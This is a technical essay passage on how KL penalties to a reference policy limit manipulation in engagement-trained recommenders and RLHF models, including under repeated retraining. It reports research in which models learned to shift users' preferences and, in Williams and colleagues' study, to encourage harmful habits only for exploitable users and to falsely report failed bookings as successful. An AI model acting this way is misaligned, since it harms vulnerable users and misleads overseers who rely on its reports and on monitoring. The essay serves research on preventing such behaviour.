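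Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation much like this one, with left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, 30 recommendations per user and the same 75 percent ceiling. They based the annoyance effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan. For left-leaning users, the trained policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their preferences. It then showed mostly right-wing posts for a quarter of the session and left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse for right-leaning users, and it did not use this strategy on centrists because nothing in the simulation could polarize them. The same pattern appeared with users who were not included in training.

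The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find such an effect, not that real feeds contain one. Tampering also brought little benefit, since a crude policy that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the best source earned similar rewards. Even so, repeated training kept producing the tampering policy.

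Most of the generative recommenders in earlier sections are trained on the score of one item or one page, which gives them little direct incentive to change anyone's preferences. The people who run them can still introduce a longer horizon by tuning the rewards. For example, if Netflix's measure of long-term satisfaction rises when members' tastes become easier to serve, its live tuning of the reward system could favor recommendations that shift tastes in that direction.

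### Anchoring the user's preferences

Carroll and colleagues propose to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone deploys it, and to penalize changes that depart from a trusted baseline. They tested the idea on simulated users because they could check the predicted preferences against the real ones only in a simulation.

In their model, a user's preferences and each item are vectors, and an item's value to the user is the inner product of the two, which is largest when they point the same way. At each step the recommender shows a mix of items, called a slate. The user picks one, favoring items that are common in the slate and close to their current preferences. Users expect future slates to resemble the current one, and their preferences drift toward those that such slates would satisfy. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which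 people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users' choices less random in certain regions of the preference space. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it has an incentive to move users' preferences into those regions.

A real platform would not know these rules. Carroll and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 histories of slates and choices under a mixture of recommenders, and trained a transformer on 7,500 of them. The network predicts the user's next preferences, and an assumed formula converts this prediction into a probability for each possible choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices users made. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it pick a slate, sampled a choice from the predicted probabilities, added both to the history and repeated these steps.

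The next step was to decide which changes to allow. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes they trust not to be particularly harmful, and they use two crude versions. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw random slates, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender at all and call natural preference shifts. If xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ their preferences at that point and vₜ their preferences under the safe shift, the distance between the two paths is

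D = Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ ].

This is the value of the chosen items under the user's current tastes, minus their value under the tastes the user would otherwise have had. It ignores changes in taste that don't affect the value of those items.

The training objective is engagement minus a multiple of D for each baseline. The researchers set both multiples to one third, so the engagement terms combine and the objective becomes a plain average of the items' value under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. They then compared reinforcement learning over the whole interaction with a myopic policy trained only for the next step, and gave both access to the true preference dynamics.

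| Policy | Value under actual preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its users came to choose items that had slightly negative value under their earlier preferences. It moved nearly everyone's preferences into one small region. The myopic policy shifted preferences in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. On the summed score, unpenalized reinforcement learning did 35 percent worse than the myopic policy, which did 40 percent worse than penalized reinforcement learning.

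The last comparison is weaker evidence for the penalized policy, because the policy was trained to maximize the same sum used to score it. The stronger evidence is that it kept users close to both baselines while losing 30 percent of engagement, in a simulation designed to reward moving them.

The penalty also worked when the recommender was trained entirely on the learned model of users. Under the true dynamics, the penalized policy scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. But under the learned model, the unpenalized policy scored 7.17, more than twice its true score, so the model underestimated the harm done by the most harmful policy. A model of preference change is also a learned predictor, and it can be wrong in the same places as a reward model.

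### What each penalty measures

A KL penalty depends on what the system recommends, whereas Carroll and colleagues' penalty depends on how the user changes, so a recommender can do well on one and badly on the other. A recommender that exactly copies a manipulative predecessor has zero KL divergence from it, however much it shifts its users' preferences. A recommender that shows random slates counts as safe under the natural-shift baseline, although its recommendations would be very far from those in any company's logs.

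The preference penalty requires a correct model of how people choose, and the researchers had to assume one. Its baselines can also be unfair to the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons and would be poorly served by a system that kept relying on their old tastes. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) goes further and studies stationary preferences as a design goal, but stationary preferences would be a bad outcome for someone trying to give up gambling videos.

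Carroll and colleagues chose their baselines as a cautious starting point and accept that these baselines will sometimes penalize harmless changes. A KL penalty is far easier to compute because it requires no theory of what people want. Its practical value depends on how much manipulation it would prevent without one.

### What an anchor on actions prevents

Penalizing a recommender for departing from the reference policy's actions works well against manipulation that looks unusual. If the reference policy rarely recommends bait, a strong enough penalty keeps it rare, as in the three-item catalog. The penalty also discourages elaborate strategies, because the divergence adds up over every step.

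The example of the annoyed partisan shows how much KL divergence this requires. Suppose the imitation model shows this user posts from the opposing side 5 percent of the time. The table compares four policies over 30 posts and gives each policy's total KL divergence from the imitation model.

| Policy | Opposing posts | Expected clicks | Final chance of clicking on own side's posts | Total KL (nats) |
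|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side only | 0 | 12.0 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Imitation model | 1.5 on average | 12.4 | 46% | 0 |
| Opposing posts 10% of the time | 3 on average | 12.8 | 54% | 0.6 |
| Seven opposing posts, then own side only | 7 | 18.0 | 75% | 22 |

The full strategy gains 5.5 clicks over the imitation model, which copies the log, but diverges from it by 22 nats. It therefore scores higher after the penalty only if β is below about 0.25 clicks per nat.

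The small advantage of tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also suggests that even a light penalty for departing from the reference policy could make a harmless policy score higher than a manipulative one, provided that the reference policy resembles the harmless one. They did not test such a penalty.

### What gets through

The strategy in the third row of the table is harder to stop. Doubling the share of opposing posts from 5 to 10 percent gains only 0.4 clicks, but it uses just 0.6 nats, so it gains more than twice as many clicks per nat as the full strategy. The feed would not look strange, because it contains the same kinds of posts in slightly different proportions.

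If influencing the user increases the reward at all, the best policy under a KL penalty still influences them, and a larger penalty weight β only makes the influence smaller. Halving a small shift in probabilities halves the reward gained from it but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. So for any β, a small enough shift gains more reward than it loses to the penalty.

Whether small shifts matter depends on how sensitive people are. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of this through a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans recruited in the summer before the 2024 US election. A browser extension reordered their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, which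 made up 10.6 percent of what participants normally saw. The extension moved these posts down for some participants, cutting their exposure by 91 percent, and added more of them for others, raising exposure by 23 percent.

Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate changes of this size with about three years of the long-run trend in these feelings in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that stop just short of zero, and the study did not follow people long enough to show whether the effects lasted.

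Raising the share of hostile posts by 23 percent takes it from 10.6 to about 13 percent of the feed. A platform that did this by making each such post slightly more likely would move only 0.003 nats per post from its old policy. The divergence in the experiment was probably larger, since the extra posts came from other participants' feeds. Cutting exposure by 91 percent in the same way would move the platform about 0.08 nats per post, or 27 times as far. A KL penalty measures how much the feed changes but not in which direction. It would therefore have resisted the cut, which warmed people's feelings, far more than the increase, which cooled them, although the two effects were similar in size.

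The experiment is evidence about influence rather than manipulation. Neither change had a measurable effect on reposts, likes or time spent, so optimizing for engagement would have been unlikely to produce either one. However, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, which could lead an optimizer to show more political content and, with it, more hostility.

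Participants viewed 158 posts a day, so 0.003 nats per post adds up to about 3.3 nats in a week, and the total is a clearer warning sign than the per-post figure. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on the situations a policy reaches could in principle detect more manipulation, but only if the record of each situation included some information about how the user had changed.

### A log that already contains the problem

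The calculations so far assume that the reference policy does not manipulate users. In practice, companies collected their logs with systems that were already maximizing engagement, and an SFT model trained on those logs copies any manipulation the systems learned.

Even a small share of manipulative sessions in the log can greatly reduce the divergence needed to manipulate users. Suppose that 5 percent of logged sessions already open with seven opposing posts and continue with the user's own side, and that the imitation model has learned this pattern as a whole. A new policy that follows the pattern in every session then has a total divergence of at most log 20, or about 3 nats, compared with 22 nats when the log contained opposing posts only at random. The strategy would now be worthwhile at a β of nearly 2 instead of 0.25. Reinforcement learning would only have to make the strategy more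 common, rather than discover it.

Carroll and colleagues point out that earlier recommenders may already have pushed the logged users' preferences to extremes, so a forecast that starts from today's users would miss that harm. They suggest estimating each person's initial preferences from their later behavior, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. This is much harder than predicting the next click, and it loses accuracy because the model recovers only the initial preferences and not the rest of the person's state of mind.

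### Engagement and what people say they want

The best evidence on how far an engagement-driven log departs from people's own judgment comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets from each of 806 users in February 2023. One set was the top ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which set each came from.

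Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. They left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. It seems to have predicted engagement well enough, so users' lower ratings of its political tweets look like the result of a target gap rather than an estimation error.

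Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Asking people what they want narrows the target gap, but it may not produce a feed that everyone would call healthy. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it could not show what a platform might find in its full supply.

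The study compared feeds at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the algorithm had changed anyone's preferences. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. The measured differences are therefore hard to interpret as the total effect of engagement ranking. Even a baseline that appears neutral can reflect the effects of earlier optimization.

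Later studies agree that the gap exists but suggest that it varies considerably between people. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable posts. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, participants produced feeds that they found more satisfying and that used more reliable sources than a feed built to maximize engagement. The study excluded four people who showed no gap, so it cannot measure how common the gap is. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent of the time participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, 29 percent of the time they preferred the baseline feed, and otherwise they had no preference.

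An SFT model trained on the tweets that people replied to or lingered over would reproduce much of this gap, and a KL penalty would help preserve it.

### Anchored chat models that learned to manipulate

Experiments on chat models come closer to a direct test, because they combine an anchor to a reference policy, real optimization and a measure of manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained safety-tuned models on feedback from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers marked good or bad. Like DPO, KTO measures the policy against the reference policy. The strength of this anchor, β, was 0.1 in most runs.

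The conversations were mostly short, with one or two replies from the model. In one setting, users described a harmful habit and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage drug use and to report bookings that had not gone through. Despite the reference policy, they moved far from the starting model, which had behaved well in nearly every setting.

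In the result most relevant to recommenders, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else sensible advice, and its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity hardly changed. A team that monitored only average drift would also see almost no change. If a policy moves 5 nats from its reference for 2 percent of users and not at all for the others, its average divergence is 0.1 nats. The penalty is no weaker in this case, because the gain in reward and the divergence both come from the same few users.

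Williams and colleagues tried two remedies other than a stronger anchor. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, similar to how OneRec runs SFT alongside reinforcement learning. Even when this data made up three quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although it improved the models' scores on safety tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about successful bookings and talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

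These models did not need a long horizon. In most of the conversations, they exploited how users rate answers without changing what the users wanted, which Williams and colleagues call feedback gaming. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering would not flag this. It is purely a target gap, because the ratings were exactly what the simulated users gave. Training a recommender on real feedback, as Kuaishou did with OneRec-V2, would therefore not prevent it.

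The results may not apply directly to a feed. Language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of those users to be easy to exploit. A chat model can also write a new argument for each person, whereas a recommender has to choose from what others have made. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback could teach models to mislead the people who check their answers. That study used factual and programming questions, and the evaluators had little at stake.

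### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A brief search found no recommender study that varied how strongly the system was held to its reference policy and measured manipulation or preference shift. Carroll and colleagues tested recommenders with and without a penalty for changes in users' preferences, but did not compare that penalty with one on the recommender's actions. Kuaishou reported signs that OneRec-V2's recommendations were bunching together, but did not report how this affected users' preferences.

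A team could get a first answer with little effort by using Carroll and colleagues' simulator. They could train an imitation model on the logged histories, run reinforcement learning from it with KL penalties of different strengths, and plot how far users' true preferences moved at each strength. The experiment would be worth running twice, once with a log from random slates and once with a log from a recommender that had already shifted its users' preferences. If the arithmetic above roughly holds, the choice of log could affect the result as much as the choice of β.

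## Does the anchor hold when the recommender is retrained on its own results?

The calculations so far cover a single round of training, but companies retrain their recommenders continually, and each round's recommendations end up in the log for the next. If the reference policy comes from that log, it also changes with each round, so the penalty limits only how far the policy can move in each round.

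### How a fixed limit starts to move

Suppose each round uses the policy from the previous round as its reference. Under the exponential formula, the first round multiplies each item's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second round does the same to the result. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling", this gives

π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a) exp(r(a)/β) ∝ π₀(a) exp(2r(a)/β),

and after k rounds

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(k r(a)/β) = π₀(a) exp( r(a)/(β/k) ).

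This is the policy that one round would produce from the original reference with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result for language models. The equivalence assumes that the reward stays the same and that every round reaches the exact optimum.

In the three-item catalog, a β of 1 was a good choice for one round of training. The table shows the results of repeated training with the same β.

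| Round | Useful | Routine | Bait | True value | KL from latest reference | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.374 | 0.009 | 0.795 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.249 | 0.074 | 0.728 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.110 | 0.398 | 0.150 | 0.42 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.019 | 0.840 | −0.690 | 0.42 | 5.4 |

By the second round, users are worse off than under the original imitation model, which had a true value of 0.749. A team that monitored only the divergence from the latest reference would get little warning, because that divergence never exceeds 0.43 nats. The four per-round divergences add up to about 1 nat, but the policy ends 5.4 nats from where it began.

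If β differs between rounds, the reciprocals add, so two rounds at β₁ and β₂ are equivalent to a single round at 1/(1/β₁ + 1/β₂). A team could therefore restore a fixed limit by doubling β every round, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. True value in the example would then never fall below 0.728, but by the tenth round β would be 512 times its original size and the policy could hardly respond to anything new.

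### Errors that average out and errors that build up

Real companies also retrain their reward models. If round i uses reward rᵢ, the same derivation gives

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( [r₁(a) + … + rₖ(a)]/β ),

so the final policy depends on the sum of every reward model along the way. Suppose one item deserves a reward higher than another's by Δ, and each new reward model adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to that difference. After k rounds the real difference contributes kΔ and the errors typically contribute about σ√k. Nine rounds multiply the real difference by nine and the errors by only three. A moving reference therefore averages out independent mistakes, but a mistake that every reward model repeats grows as fast as the real differences do.

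Fresh feedback can work better than averaging. In the example, the first round raises the bait from 0.1 to 0.9 percent of recommendations, so the company gets nine times as much feedback on it. If the original score was an estimation error, the new data may show that users leave at once, and the second reward model may lower the score from 3 to −1. True value then rises to 0.863 in the second round and 0.909 in the third. But if the problem is a target gap, the second reward model still scores the bait at 3, and the results in the table above don't change.

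*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies models that retrain on their own output after someone has filtered it. Retraining does not lower the average exponential of the true reward if that exponential is positively correlated with the exponential of the filter's score across the current model's output. This condition has to hold again in every round. In the three-item catalog, it holds for the first round but fails for the second, because by then the bait is nine times as common. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee has the same problem because it needs the correlation to hold under the reference policy, so a team that moves the reference would have to survey users again each time.

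### The moving reference at Kuaishou

OneRec's anchor is an SFT loss on a live stream of sessions, so it changes by design. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, this loss is meant both to follow users' changing interests in real time and to keep the model from drifting too far from its pretrained version. These goals conflict once the stream contains the model's own recommendations.

When the first OneRec was a small experiment, almost all of its training data came from Kuaishou's older pipeline, which served as an outside reference. By the time of OneRec-V2, some of the data came from OneRec's own recommendations. In Kuaishou's local services business, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*, OneRec took over every request after a test in which sales value rose 21 percent, and the gains then grew. From then on, new logs there would contain no recommendations from the older system.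 The sales figures don't show how the recommendations changed over later rounds of retraining.

OneRec's SFT also discards the half of sessions with the shortest play time, so imitation itself optimizes engagement. Suppose one kind of session survives this filter 60 percent of the time and another kind 40 percent. Each round of imitation then multiplies the ratio of the first kind to the second by 1.5, and ten rounds multiply it by about 58. In practice the cutoff would change as the sessions changed, and any sessions from the older pipeline would slow the shift toward the first kind.

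*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. In its setup, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the model is the same as one trained with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty of strength 1/t, even though the process never trains a reward model or runs reinforcement learning.

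They then retrained an image generator on its own output, keeping 2,500 of every 50,000 images and favoring those that a classifier labeled confidently. Some of the ten categories gradually displaced others, even though the score was not defined to favor any category, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some than others. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly even and the average score still rose before leveling off.

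### A small step, ten thousand times

Drift also adds up within a single round, because one person sees many recommendations. The KL divergence over a sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. At 0.01 nats per recommendation, 10,000 recommendations total 100 nats. OneRec can process histories of up to 100,000 videos, which at that rate would total 1,000 nats.

A step of 0.01 nats is small, but it can raise one type of video from 10 to about 14.5 percent of a feed. Someone who watches 10,000 videos would then see about 1,450 of that type instead of 1,000.

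After 200 such recommendations, the total divergence K is 2 nats, so the √(K/2) bound for scores between 0 and 1 reaches 1, the whole scale. The penalty then guarantees nothing about outcomes that depend on the full sequence, such as whether someone has picked up a habit they regret. At the rate participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment viewed posts, a user would reach that point in less than two days. People's habits may still change very little, but something other than the penalty would have to explain it.

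This happens even if the company never updates the reference model. A frozen model still bases its predictions on each user's current history, which the new policy has helped shape. If the new policy fills someone's feed with prank videos, the frozen model will predict more prank videos, and the policy can keep showing them with almost no penalty. The same effect helped the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, where its first few empty messages made later ones more likely under the reference model.

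### When moving the reference helped

The β/k result suggests that resetting the reference is a roundabout way to weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on language models that summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the training comparisons and scored the results. One set of runs kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, while another replaced it with the current policy every 200 training steps. The learned reward model stayed the same. The table shows how often the gold model scored each model's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

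| Language model | SFT | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Three of the four models improved by 8 to 16 points, and the fourth hardly changed. For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers tried a range of weaker fixed penalties, and none matched the resets. A schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i didn't match them either, although it should lead to the same ideal policy as the resets in every round. In one comparison, runs with resets and with a weaker penalty reached similar proxy rewards at about the point the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. If both had reached the same ideal policy, their gold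 rewards would also have been equal, so the assumption of exact optimization must have failed.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Flawed rewards often have narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy would sharply lower the score. After each reset, the policy moves quickly and then settles into a flatter region. In their experiments, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers as the policy settled. The next round therefore starts where the reward is more reliable, and the new reference keeps the policy nearby. Longer rounds worked better, which fits this explanation because they gave the policy more time to settle.

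The benefit did not extend to every task. On general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference by half a point for the smallest model, but lost by half a point for the mid-sized one and by 3.6 points for the largest. Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, the summarization experiment provides no evidence about the target gap.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the more realistic case of fresh labels every round. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labeled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. Proxy and gold rewards moved closer together with each round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold reward even at that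 distance. Training the reward model on all labels so far worked better than using only the newest ones. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

However, the best policies in this study came from restarting from the SFT model each round. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new labels, because the policy had become too narrow to explore enough to recover. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better and brought steady improvement, but it could not fix runs that had gone badly wrong.

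The strength of the penalty probably explains much of the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, which was several times stronger than their best fixed penalties. Each new reference was therefore still a good policy. Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, and their first policy had already overoptimized badly when it became the next starting point. Differences in reward scale make these values hard to compare exactly, but are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold on their own.

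### What feedback loops do to recommenders

Researchers simulated recommenders that retrain on their own results long before anyone trained recommenders the way chatbots are trained. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), users' behavior became more alike as the loop repeated, and the users who benefited least from the recommendations were the most affected. The simulation tool *T-RECS* (2021) reproduced the main result, measuring how much more similar users' choices overlapped than they would under perfect recommendations. This excess overlap usually jumped and then fell or grew more slowly when the recommender was trained once, but it became much larger with repeated training.

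Later work found more mixed effects. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon shopping data and found that individuals bought a wider variety of products while overall demand concentrated on a few popular ones. Both can happen if everyone adds the same bestsellers to their shopping. A follow-up on retail and music, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), again found that individuals' consumption could diversify as they followed more recommendations. Popular items often gained, but the effect on overall demand depended on the recommender and the market.

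These simulations did not test a KL penalty, and a recommender can narrow what people see without harming them. However, the simulations show that the effects of one round of training can poorly predict the effects of repeated training.

There is much less evidence from live systems. Kuaishou compared training OneRec-V2 with and without OneRec's own recommendations, but only in a short test. On the main app, including them changed the effect on videos viewed from −0.90 to +0.72 percent and reduced the gain in watch time from 1.05 to 0.65 percent. Views of new uploads fell when OneRec-V2 handled all requests. This drop is more worrying over many rounds of retraining, because each new log could contain fewer of those videos than the last.

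### Choosing a reference that lasts

The next table uses the three-item catalog to show how the choice of reference affects true value, comparing four references at a β of 1. In the "target gap" columns, users engage with the bait as predicted. In the "corrected" columns, feedback from the first round lowers the bait's score to −1. The slow reference moves a tenth of the way toward the latest policy each round, measured in log probabilities.

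| Reference | Target gap, round 3 | Target gap, round 10 | Corrected, round 3 | Corrected, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Slow | 0.797 | 0.748 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| Half original log, half latest policy | 0.542 | −0.777 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Replaced every round | 0.150 | −1.000 | 0.909 | 0.997 |

The same reference gains the most when feedback corrects the error and loses the most when it doesn't, and a team cannot tell from engagement data alone which case it is in. In the target-gap case, the slow reference takes 11 rounds to reach the policy that full replacement reaches in two, and 21 rounds to reach the one that full replacement reaches in three. This delay is useful if someone uses it to find out whether users regret what they watch.

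Freezing the reference has a drawback that the example doesn't show, because its catalog never changes. If a frozen model gives a new video a probability of one in ten million, raising that to 1 percent requires a predicted reward about 11.5β above that of typical items. With scores between 0 and 1, this is impossible unless β is below 0.09. Semantic IDs reduce the problem, since a new video can share codes with older ones and get some of their probability. But the frozen model has no data on new trends, and a strong penalty would keep the recommender close to users' old tastes. In their image models, He and colleagues refresh the reference for a similar reason, since the penalty from a static reference comes to dominate as the policy improves, which slows learning.

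They also apply the penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of images whose scores look least reliable, which are those the training reward ranks far higher than two other reward models do. A recommender could use the same test to catch estimation errors without penalizing good new items. The test would not catch a target gap if all the reward models had learned from the same clicks.

Mixing original data into each round is a compromise. In the example, the bait ends up with 88 percent of recommendations when half the data is original, and about 6 percent when nine-tenths is. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit for their model of user choice, in which users choose among K options. If λ is the ratio of filtered output to reference data, the policy never moves more than −log(1 − λ(K − 1)) nats from the reference, provided the model's own output makes up less than 1/K of the training data. With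 four options, an output share of one-fifth gives a limit of 1.4 nats, while a share of one-quarter gives no guarantee.

A company can also try to break the loop by showing some random recommendations and training the reference on users' responses to them. An item's frequency in this log no longer depends on how often earlier systems promoted it. But there may have been good reasons to show some items less often. If users responded to the three items in proportion to their predicted engagement, the bait would attract two-thirds of the responses to random recommendations, compared with 0.1 percent of the original reference. Random data does not always produce more varied recommendations either. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender trained on its own results homogenized users more than one trained on random data in one setting, and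 less in another.

Random recommendations also make the service worse for users, because most of them are bad. OneRec trains on about 18 billion examples a day. If one in a thousand of these came from random recommendations, a catalog of a billion videos would get 18 million random views a day, or one view per video every eight weeks. Choosing at random from a shortlist of plausible videos would give better data and show users fewer bad videos, but the shortlist would come from a recommender. Random traffic may therefore be more useful for testing the reward model than for building the reference, since 18 million responses a day are plenty for measuring the reward model's average error on videos that the recommender seldom shows.
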